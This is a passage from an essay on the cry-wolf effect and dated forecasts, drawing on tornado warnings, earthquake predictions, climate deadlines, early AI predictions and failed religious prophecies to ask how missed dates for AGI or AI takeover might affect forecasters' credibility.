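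People's impressions barely follow the official ratio, so studies of the two can easily disagree. But Trainor and Lim both compared the official ratio with what people said they had done, and their results still differ by more than chance would readily explain. Lim's first two surveys imply that when the ratio is ten points higher, the odds of acting are multiplied by between 0.97 and 1.15 (a 95% confidence interval). Trainor's estimate is 0.82, well below that range.

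The regions, dates and definitions of "action" differed, and phone alerts had spread by the time of the later surveys, but the more likely explanation is that 17 places are too few. Lim's surveys deserve more weight on whether the official ratio changes what people do, because they covered counties across 12 states. The surveys don't refute the casualty data, so a modest cry-wolf effect for tornadoes remains plausible. None of this evidence suggests that people stop responding altogether, even though about three in four warnings are false.

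False alarms probably have stronger effects in the laboratory because experimenters usually tell participants straight away whether each alarm was true, so participants notice the false ones. Outside the laboratory, people also ignore warnings for reasons unrelated to false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed put as Hurricane Ike approached in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". He suggests that part of the reason may be that leaving involves a certain loss, and people often prefer to risk a possible loss instead.

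### Fewer false alarms, or a stated probability?

Forecasters who worry about crying wolf can try to issue fewer false alarms, or they can tell people how likely the event is. LeClerc and Joslyn tested both approaches in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting had a cost, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and a computerised aid's recommendation. The experimenters varied how often the aid recommended salting on nights that stayed above freezing.

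In an experiment cited by Lim and colleagues, slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice or how well they decided, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both. Lim and colleagues describe the effect of increasing false alarms as only moderate.

Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. An aid can avoid nearly all false alarms only by giving no warning on nights when a freeze is uncertain, so it misses some freezes.

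A bare recommendation to salt the roads looks wrong whenever the night stays warm, while a 40% chance of freezing doesn't. That may be why the probability helped, although participants may also have just found it useful for deciding. They had an advantage that people outside the laboratory often lack, since they made the same decision over and over and saw how each night turned out. (Whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a source less is a separate matter, taken up later.)

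### The cost of missing the event

Avoiding false alarms can mean missing real events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that American forecasters had begun to focus on reducing false alarms, partly because a survey had found residents growing complacent about sirens. Between 2011 and 2015 the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. Some of the missed tornadoes were very weak, but 17 percentage points is still a lot to lose in detection for a three-point drop in the false alarm ratio.

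Holding back warnings to avoid false alarms may not protect trust. Research by Ripberger and colleagues links both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service.

For volcanoes, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, put prices on both kinds of error. They ran a machine-learning forecast on past seismic data to see what would have happened if officials had closed the area each time the estimated risk passed a threshold. The expected cost of following such a forecast is

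*C* × *b* + *L* × *m*,

where *C* is the cost of a false alarm, *b* is the number of false alarms, *L* is the loss from a missed eruption and *m* is the share of eruptions missed. A lower threshold raises *b* and reduces *m*.

A cost analysis of an eruption forecast for Whakaari, the New Zealand island volcano that killed 22 people in 2019, assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million loss. An average missed eruption therefore costs $4 million, as much as eight false alarms. Under these assumptions, the forecast would have cut total costs by about 36% over roughly a decade. For Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the estimated reduction in losses was 90%, despite 40 false alarms. That estimate rests on a single eruption, and both estimates depend on officials acting in time.

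The calculation also assumes that people obey the fortieth closure as readily as the first. If each false alarm instead made visitors 1% less likely to obey the next warning, 67% of those who would have obeyed at the start would still do so after 40 false alarms. With a 5% drop each time, only 13% would. How many false alarms officials should tolerate therefore depends on the size of the cry-wolf effect, on which the tornado studies give conflicting results. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future models include trust that falls after false alarms and recovers after correct ones. They also point out that people still evacuate for tsunami warnings, even though these are often false.

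In hindsight, people have judged false alarms about volcanoes less harshly than failures to warn. According to Ardid and colleagues, people later considered the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, in Guadeloupe, justified, although the feared eruption never came. The failures to warn before the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, and before the eruptions of Ontake and Whakaari drew lasting criticism.

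### Which steps carry over to AI?

These studies cover warnings that official bodies issue repeatedly about familiar hazards, each for a small area and a short period. An AI date may be years away, experts dispute it, and the predicted event has never happened before, so the four steps don't all apply equally well to AI timelines.

A missed AI forecast should be easier to notice than a false tornado warning, at least for people who follow the subject. A calendar year ends for everyone at once, whereas a tornado can miss one street and hit another. The National Weather Service had no system for announcing its false alarms, but AI forecasters have critics who will announce theirs. Some critics called forecasts for 2027 false alarms well over a year before 2027 began. A missed forecast is harder to notice when the milestone is vague, and most of the public may never have heard the forecast.

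People will probably blame AI forecasters for false alarms too, and could well blame them more harshly than weather forecasters. A third of Trainor's respondents thought of false alarms as warnings without good cause, even though weather forecasters gain little by warning of a tornado they don't expect. Listeners can more easily suspect a motive when company leaders name a near date for AGI, since they may be trying to impress investors, or when campaigners do, since they may be trying to get a law passed. Listeners can also point to an expert who disagreed at the time. Forecasters can still give the explanation that Mackie recommends, but it will be more convincing if they gave a probability beforehand, because one first mentioned after the date has passed sounds like an excuse.

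Perceived errors should lower trust in AI forecasts too, but it is hard to say by how much. Weather forecasters can win trust back because a tornado follows about one warning in four. An AI takeover would happen at most once. Until it does, every dated warning that expires will look like a false alarm, so good and bad forecasters alike will have a false-alarm rate of 100%. The best that forecasters can do in the meantime is to be right about smaller things, such as test scores or how much code AI writes.

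On the other hand, AI forecasts involve few repetitions. Wiczorek and Meyer's students worked through 280 products with their automated aid, whereas each forecast year passes only once. Mackie distinguishes the response to a single false alarm from the response to repeated ones. If 2027 passed without the predicted event, it would be a single false alarm to people who judged each forecaster separately. But if one forecaster names 2027, another 2028 and a third 2029, and all three are wrong, people who lump them together will hear three false alarms in three years.

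Quiet years may also make people less worried even if they still trust the forecasters. LeClerc describes evidence that people judge an unlikely event to be less likely when they learn about it from experience than when they read a description of it. So far, people know about AI takeover only from descriptions, but each year without one gives them some experience of it not happening.

Warnings about AI differ most from hazard warnings in what people can do about them. Someone under a tornado warning can walk to the basement in a minute without anyone's permission. Most people who hear a warning about AI have no similar way to protect themselves. Governments and companies make the decisions that matter, and for them acting might mean delaying a valuable product or passing an unpopular law. Hazard studies provide little evidence about how such organisations react when a predicted date passes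 without the event.

Officials can also look for other evidence, as more than half of Lim's respondents said they would after a false alarm. In 2026 the White House took some AI dangers more seriously because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, even though its advisers had dismissed imminent AGI the year before. A government that distrusts forecasters can still act if it sees the danger in some other way. But it needs clear signs while there is still time to respond, and hikers on Ontake had few before it erupted.

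## What happened after dated warnings about earthquakes, climate and early AI passed?

Dated predictions of a Missouri earthquake, a climate catastrophe and advances in AI are closer precedents for dated AGI forecasts than tornado warnings are. Experts and would-be experts made these predictions publicly, and many of the dates have passed.

### The Missouri earthquake that never came

Iben Browning, a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. People there had reason to listen, because the three largest known earthquakes in the stable interior of a continent had struck the area in 1811 and 1812, and television had shown the damage from a large earthquake near San Francisco in October 1989.

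Browning thought that the pull of the Moon and Sun, which slightly deforms solid ground as well as the sea, could set off an earthquake on a fault that was close to breaking. The pull would be strong that week. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) explains why seismologists disagreed. By Browning's own method, the peak was only 0.6% higher than one in December 1982 and slightly lower than one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had followed either. Seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the New Madrid area in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000.

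The prediction spread anyway, largely because David Stewart, who ran a university centre for earthquake studies in Missouri, vouched for Browning's record. In July 1990 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported Stewart's views under the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and newspapers across the region repeated the story. Browning said he had predicted the San Francisco earthquake. A Memphis newspaper had introduced him as the scientist who predicted it, according to Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*. The federal panel that evaluates earthquake predictions at first thought this one too insignificant to examine, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) didn't request a full evaluation until late September.

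By then many people were preparing. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their insurance, and up to 40,000 of the state's pupils missed school on 3 December. About 30 television and radio vans drove to New Madrid. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

A single failed 50% forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster. But Browning had also given roughly even odds to earthquakes in Tokyo and on California's Hayward fault, and Stewart's memo put the chance of at least one of the three at 87%. A reader might have started out thinking that Browning was as likely to be right as a seismologist who considered all three nearly impossible. The miss at New Madrid should have lowered that reader's confidence in Browning from 50% to 33%, and all three misses together should have lowered it to about 12%.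 According to the memo, Browning was also "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere in a wide band of northern latitudes, and that didn't happen either.

Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major surveyed the same panel of people about the prediction before and after the date. *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006) reports that 46.7% said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction, and 16.7% said they would pay more. The survey also suggested that the news media had contributed a good deal to this effect but escaped the blame. Seismologists did blame the media, and Max Wyss told Martello in *Seismologists Grumble About ‘Quack’ Quake Predictions*, "We [seismologists] are very angry with the news media." An earlier paper, *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster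 doesn't happen* (Major and Atwood, 1997), reports that some people came to find media messages about the prediction less believable, others found them more believable, and others didn't change their minds.

The 46.7% is fairly direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect after one dated prediction. It is also evidence of spillover, because the answers concerned future earthquake predictions in general, and any serious one would come from seismologists, who had rejected Browning's. But people were describing what they expected to do, and ignoring the next prediction may be sensible. Spence and colleagues thought a reliable way to predict earthquakes might be decades away, so residents were right to distrust precise dates.

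Browning's failed prediction could have done harm by persuading people that New Madrid was safe, when seismologists thought there was about an even chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake there within 15 to 30 years. The evidence on whether it did so is mixed. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared. But State Farm's applications for earthquake insurance in Missouri fell from about 2,000 a day before the date to about 50 a day after it. Browning died in July 1991, before it was clear whether anyone would listen to him again.

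### A 95% forecast from the experts

The USGS had its own dated forecast at the same time. Magnitude 6 earthquakes had struck near Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps averaged 22 years, so the next was expected around 1988. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh gave a 95% chance that it would come by the end of 1992. Some later accounts extend the window into 1993. The federal panel that later dismissed Browning's prediction endorsed this one, and California and the USGS each paid $1 million to start installing instruments across the area.

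No such earthquake came within the window. As it was closing, the panel set up a working group to find out why. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* reports the group's finding that the gaps between earthquakes were less regular than their average suggests, because the 1934 earthquake came after only 12 years and the next took 32. Bakun and Lindh had assumed that strain built up at a constant rate and that every earthquake released the same amount. Their model allowed them to set the 1934 earthquake aside, which made the others look evenly spaced and produced a very narrow window. The working group concluded that the model was too simple, and that the forecast should have included the chance that the model was wrong.

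An invented example shows how much difference that could make. Suppose the seismologists had been 70% confident in their model and had otherwise assumed a 1 in 22 chance of an earthquake each year, which gives a 31% chance of at least one over the eight years from 1985 to 1992. Their combined forecast would have been 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 31%, or about 76%, leaving a 24% chance of a miss instead of 5%. Lifland and his co-authors faced a similar problem in November 2026, when METR's estimate suggested that their model was wrong.

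The Parkfield earthquake prediction was a false alarm, and so was a shorter alert issued while it was in effect. In October 1992 a small earthquake nearby set off the highest level of alert, which meant a 37% chance of the predicted earthquake within 72 hours. The state alerted local officials in under an hour, and three days later officials held a news conference to announce that the alert was over. The counties' reviews were very positive, but they reflect the views of officials, and the working group wrote that there was still much to learn about how the public responds to apparent false alarms.

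The working group now estimated the chance of an earthquake at about 10% a year. It said it was a "misconception" that the experiment had failed just because a narrow window had closed, and recommended continuing the experiment. The earthquake came in 2004. At 10% a year, the chance of no earthquake from 1993 through 2003 was 31%, so the wait was reasonably consistent with the revised forecast.

The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN) states that the timing of the 1985 Parkfield earthquake prediction "clearly failed". *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (Jackson and Kagan, 2006) argues that the 2004 earthquake was late, differed in character from the predicted one, and was no more than would be expected from a simple statistical baseline.

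The USGS forecast has a Brier score of 0.90 and Browning's New Madrid forecast has 0.25, where lower is better. Yet the USGS continued its experiment, and Bakun was lead author of *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005). Colleagues evidently judged him by more than one missed date. They could inspect his data and see which assumption had failed, and the instruments he had helped justify were in place when the earthquake came.

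### Seventy-nine climate apocalypses

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collects 79 predictions of catastrophe caused by climate change, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The forecasters ranged from scientists to public figures such as Prince Charles. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. Nobody keeps a register of such predictions, so any collection probably overrepresents those dramatic enough to be remembered.

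All 48 apocalyptic climate forecasts in the collection were almost bound to be wrong because, as David Rode pointed out, people can only observe such forecasts failing. The collection therefore can't show how accurate climate forecasts are in general. Some of the predictions were also hard to check. Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted by a certain date, then repeated the warning with a new date, which didn't help his case. When such a date passes, nobody can tell whether a later collapse has become unavoidable.

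*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a Carnegie Mellon University press release about Rode and Fischbeck's study, reports that about 43% of the forecasts included no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half. Forecasts that included uncertainty had a smaller online presence, measured by the number of search results. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may really be a preference for certainty.

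That may be right, but fame could explain some of the pattern. A prince's prediction will get more search results than a climatologist's, whether or not the prince hedges it. The finding does fit the AI forecasts in the first section, where headlines often left out the probabilities.

The average predicted date was 22 years away for predictions made before 2000 and 21 years away for those made since. A single forecaster can honestly keep giving a date that is equally far off, as the earlier example of an unpredictable discovery showed. This is harder to defend when forecasters give no probability, because readers can't tell a careful revision from a repeated guess.

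Paul Fischbeck compared these forecasters to the boy who cried wolf, and said that after many failures he might be unwilling to take the next forecast seriously. The study counted forecasts and search results but did not measure anyone's trust in climate science. Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to earn trust for big predictions by regularly making smaller ones over shorter periods.

### Twelve years to save the planet

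In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, concluded that at the current rate the world would probably reach 1.5°C of warming between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. Campaigners and newspapers took the low end of that range, and 12 years became the most famous climate deadline. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, trace the deadline to another IPCC finding, that staying below 1.5°C would require the world to cut emissions by about half by 2030. Either way, campaigners and newspapers turned a date for crossing a threshold or cutting emissions into a date for catastrophe.

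Roz Pidcock, a former head of communications for an IPCC working group, told The ORB that 2030 was never part of the messaging and that the deadline "came as a surprise". According to Resilience, scientists who wrote the report have said it is wrong to read it as setting a 12-year deadline. People may still hold the deadline against them if 2030 passes and life goes on.

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. They argue that a countdown suggests a sudden disaster, while the effects of climate change are more likely to be gradual and intermittent, so people may become cynical about the science when no disaster arrives on time. They also think deadlines produce bad policy, because a government that can't meet one has an incentive to move it. It could let temperatures overshoot for a while, or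 reflect sunlight back into space, which would cool the planet without cutting emissions. Their other concern is that talk of an emergency could help to justify authoritarian rule.

A blogger writing as Sou (2019) replied in *Don't kill climate deadlines* that nobody can plan without dates. Sou argued that people who miss a deadline often finish the job a bit late, but may never start if they don't have one. Sou would rather put up with attacks on science because the world didn't end than be blamed for letting it end, and holds governments responsible for missed emissions targets. Wagner and Samaras take a middle position. They call the 12-year deadline much too precise, but think a date about a decade away is near enough to focus minds and far enough off to allow for replacing cars and power plants.

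The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of dates. Sou defends deadlines for action, and missing one reflects badly on whoever failed to act. Asayama and colleagues worry most about predicted dates of disaster, which make the forecaster look bad if the disaster doesn't happen by then. The public heard "12 years" as a predicted date of disaster, when scientists had supplied something closer to a deadline for action. "AGI by 2027" is a forecast of an event, so Sou's defence doesn't cover it, though it could cover a demand that governments agree on safety rules by 2027.

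Only one part of this dispute has been tested directly. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment with over 1,000 people. Some read an article with the deadline, some read an article that rejected it, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, those who read about the deadline saw climate change as a greater threat, were more willing to make it a government priority, and felt more able to do something about it. The researchers found no sign of the despair that critics had predicted. Those who read the rejection also felt more able to act, but their support for political action did not rise.

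This is decent evidence against the claim that deadlines paralyse people. It doesn't show whether warnings stay credible after a deadline passes, since 2030 was still years away when people read the articles. Other research gives less reason to expect that stressing urgency will have much effect. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Rinscheid and Fesenfeld, 2021) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments with 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States.

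One climate deadline has already passed. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate negotiations, and other prominent figures published a list in *Nature* of what the world had to achieve by 2020. Jesse Reynolds, an environmental law scholar, checked the list in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020).

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
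| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Finance for climate action reaches $1 trillion a year | $546 billion (2018) |
| Green bonds exceed $810 billion a year | perhaps $255 billion (2019) |

The world was on course to miss every specific target. It was about to meet the main goal, for emissions to start falling by 2020, but only because the coronavirus had shut down much of the economy. Reynolds offered the opinion that missed deadlines discourage supporters and give opponents an argument, especially if advocates then announce a later deadline. His examples do show that old predictions stay in circulation. Critics still quote the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

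### Did missed dates cause the first AI winter?

AI researchers have made dated predictions before. According to *The Lighthill Report*, an anonymous online history, Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

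In the usual account, AI lost its funding after its promises failed. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and submitted a harsh report in 1972, which the council published the following year. An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, research continued at only a few universities and did not revive on a large scale until 1983.

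Disappointment played a part. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that the council had become concerned that British AI research wasn't delivering the promised results. Lighthill wrote that expectations had been "frequently disappointed", and gave machine translation and speech recognition as examples.

The dates themselves can't have mattered much, because most of them hadn't passed when Lighthill finished his report. Only Simon's ten-year prediction had expired. His twenty-year prediction ran until 1985, the generation Minsky had allowed for his had barely begun, and the earliest date in the *Life* remark was 1973.

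Lighthill also had a technical objection, independent of anyone's promises. Many AI programs searched through possibilities, whose number multiplies with every step. If a program has ten options at each step, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. He therefore doubted that faster computers would solve this problem. He criticised general-purpose robot research most harshly, because he could not see what it was for, but he thought that work on automation and on modelling the brain had made respectable progress.

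Other causes had little to do with forecasts. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The council was also receiving more and more AI grant applications. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, wanted an American computer, and its researchers were quarrelling so badly that the university considered moving one group to another department. In the United States, the military's research agency also cut AI funding in the early 1970s, where a 1969 law had already restricted the military to funding research with a clear military purpose.

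Inflated expectations probably made the British cuts easier to justify, but there is little reason to think a missed date caused them. The cuts affected people in Edinburgh and elsewhere, not the two Americans whose predictions are now famous. One of those two, Simon, shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 1975 and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978.

Researchers kept predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 such predictions. The most common prediction put it 15 to 25 years from when it was made, about as far ahead as the predicted climate apocalypses. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and as a group their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from those that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates based on intuition, but a weaker reason to distrust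 recent forecasts, which can at least draw on measurements of what AI systems do.

### Who kept their standing

Neither hedging nor being right later explains who kept their standing in these cases. Browning gave a 50% chance of an earthquake at New Madrid and is remembered as a crank, while the seismologists who gave a 95% chance of one at Parkfield went on advising California. Simon and Minsky were honoured decades before computers could do what they had predicted.

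Like the Parkfield seismologists, they had done other work that colleagues valued. Browning had done none in seismology. Ehrlich shared the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in ecology, in 1990, long after the famines he had predicted failed to arrive on the scale he expected. The prize did not impress his opponents, who have kept quoting his predictions. A missed date seems to damage a forecaster's credibility less among people who know their other work than among people who know only the prediction. If so, AI researchers whose dates pass can expect more patience from each other than from politicians.

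The Parkfield scientists also explained what had gone wrong and published a new probability, whereas Prince Charles just named another date. It is unclear whether the explanation protected the scientists' credibility, because they already had the trust of the officials who paid for the work, and nobody surveyed Californians to see whether they had noticed.

The evidence for all of this is thin. New Madrid is the only case with a survey of how people reacted when the date passed, and that survey concerned a forecaster whom almost every expert had disowned. People also remember these predictions largely because they failed so publicly, so the record leaves out experts whose dates passed without anyone caring, which may be the usual outcome.

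## What happens to followers when a predicted end does not come?

When a date passes, the forecaster can lose credibility with outsiders, and people inside the movement have to decide what to believe next. Some may have changed careers, given money or stopped saving for retirement because of the forecast. The best-known answer from psychology is that they will believe more firmly than before and try harder to convert others. That claim comes mostly from a study of one small group near Chicago in 1954, and the evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests.

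### The flood of 21 December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Kelly (2025) recounts in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that the followers practised a password ("I left my hat at home"), made passports out of stamped envelopes and removed all the metal from their clothes. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of the most important followers, lost his job at Michigan State University for promoting the prophecy too aggressively.

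The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover, along with several paid observers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes how the saucers repeatedly failed to arrive when predicted. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers had turned most reporters away before the date, but now they contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the aliens came late.

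Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other, with their actions or with the facts. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can't comfortably admit that it was false. Winning converts relieves the discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true if more people share it. The psychologists expected believers to react this way only if five conditions held:

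1. They are deeply convinced, and the belief affects how they live.
2. They have committed themselves in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and the believers recognise that.
5. They have other believers to support them.

### What the researchers' notes revealed

The book's argument depends on the group having recruited little before the date and much more after it. Kelly, an independent scholar, read the researchers' notes in Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the recruiting had begun months before the date. In the spring of 1954, Martin's messages already included instructions to spread the news. The book says that apparently none of the more than 50 recipients of Laughead's first announcement published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did that September. Members also told five visiting teenagers that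 only 144,000 people would be saved and pressed them to accept that they were among that number.

The psychologists interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a cemetery-plot salesman came to the house, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. In their book, the psychologists treat this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after a saucer had failed to appear, Martin spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the psychologists use his visit to illustrate the group's energetic recruiting.

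The researchers also influenced the events they had come to observe. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers didn't come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered with a speech that fits the theory well: "I've turned my back on the world. I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his own doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer had introduced herself with an invented dream about being rescued from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

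The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later took another name and attracted new followers, who published 24 volumes of her teachings. The volumes contain no defense of the flood prediction or of the message that explained away its failure.

Kelly's evidence largely refutes the claim that failure made the group start recruiting. It is less clear whether the members kept their beliefs. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space, and in May 1955 the Laugheads waited for another saucer that a different psychic had predicted. Kelly doesn't count this as keeping their beliefs, because Festinger and his colleagues meant belief in the specific prophecy. But Laughead suggested afterwards that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like reinterpreting the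 prophecy than abandoning it. The historian Aaron Gulyas also told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting was rather narrow, and that Kelly might have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticized scholars for judging the original study only by its claim about recruiting.

The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one case. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a *Psychology Today* column co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, points out that thousands of experiments have since tested the theory, which never implied that a failed prediction always strengthens belief or does so permanently. In one experiment, Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who thought the article was genuine came to believe more strongly in his divinity. A large 2024 attempt to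 replicate a different dissonance effect confirmed only one of two predictions, though the column disputes the method. Even if the theory is right about individuals, it doesn't follow that movements grow when their prophecies fail.

### Do groups usually survive?

Other researchers looked for a burst of recruiting after failed prophecies and didn't find one. In 1962 Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. Melton (1985) retells the story in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*. About 135 people went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed there for 42 days. When they came out, their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They then reread their prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They believed God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world.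 Although reporters were watching, the group made no extra effort to win converts.

Kelly summarises three later studies with similar results. Joseph Zygmunt (1970) found that the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, recruited less after each failure. Singelenberg (1989) found that a failed prophecy about 1975 hurt recruiting among Dutch Witnesses. Robert Balch and colleagues (1983) studied a Baha'i group that had wrongly predicted an apocalypse, and found that it became smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic.

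Scholars disagree more about whether groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton rejected Festinger's claim about recruiting but thought that failed prophecies tend to strengthen groups. In his view, outsiders mistake the prediction for the whole religion, when members also have other beliefs, rituals and friendships. Members usually decide that the prophecy came true invisibly.

His best example is the Millerites, Americans who expected Christ to return in October 1843 and then on two later dates in 1844. William Miller, whose calculations they had followed, confessed his error, but most of his estimated 50,000 followers weren't ready to give up. One of them, Hiram Edson, had waited in his barn with other believers until midnight on 22 October 1844. He came to think they had been right about the date but wrong about the event, and that Christ had entered the innermost part of a temple in heaven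 that day instead of leaving it for Earth. The people who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists, who now number in the millions.

Groups that set another checkable date did worse. Some Millerites chose new dates, including one in 1854, and after each disappointment fewer people accepted the next date. In England in 1814, the prophet Joanna Southcott announced at the age of 64 that she would bear a holy child, but died without having one. A follower, George Turner, kept most of the movement together by teaching that the child had gone straight to heaven. He then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and when it didn't, he lost his authority.

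In a 1999 review of the research, Lorne Dawson agreed with Melton that many groups survive, but he warned against relying on Martin's group because so many of its members were researchers. Kelly disputes that many groups survive in a second paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025). He argues that the research suffers from survivorship bias, because groups that lasted are easier to find and study than groups that fell apart.

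Suppose, for example, that 100 groups see their prophecies fail and only 30 survive. If scholars hear about 27 of the survivors but only 14 of the 70 that dissolved, they will know of 41 groups, about two thirds of which survived, even though only 30% of all the groups did.

Kelly also checked the examples. Of five groups Melton used to show survival, two collapsed immediately, one lost a great many members and one can't be traced. Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor although, according to his own source, it no longer existed. Across the published case studies, Kelly finds that the group most often ceased to exist.

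This is a strong objection to the idea that groups usually survive, but the title claims more than the evidence supports. A group that dissolves after a failed prophecy may have been about to dissolve anyway. Kelly himself quotes a historian of the UFO movement who found that some local saucer clubs lasted only a few months. To show that the failure was fatal, researchers would need to compare these groups with similar ones that never named a date.

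Kelly and Melton also describe the shelter group differently. Melton reports that its members said their faith was stronger, while Kelly writes that the failure did not produce lasting conviction. Both accounts could be accurate, because what people say in front of their leader a few hours after leaving a shelter is poor evidence of what they will believe a year later.

Kelly also found, more importantly for AI, that groups that base a prophecy on an authority many outsiders accept, such as the Bible, do better after it fails than groups that rely on one person's revelations. A Millerite who stopped trusting Miller's arithmetic still had the Bible and millions of fellow Christians. Martin's followers had no reason to expect a flood on that date except her messages.

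### Is AI forecasting a millenarian belief?

Millenarians expect an imminent event that will end or transform the world. The comparison with AI forecasting has some basis, since both can involve a named year, a close community, and a few people who think they have seen what everyone else is missing. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 essay by a member of the online forum LessWrong, describes parents who had lived through warnings about unbreathable air, overpopulation, the millennium computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. They reacted to each new warning with "Oh. Yep. This again."

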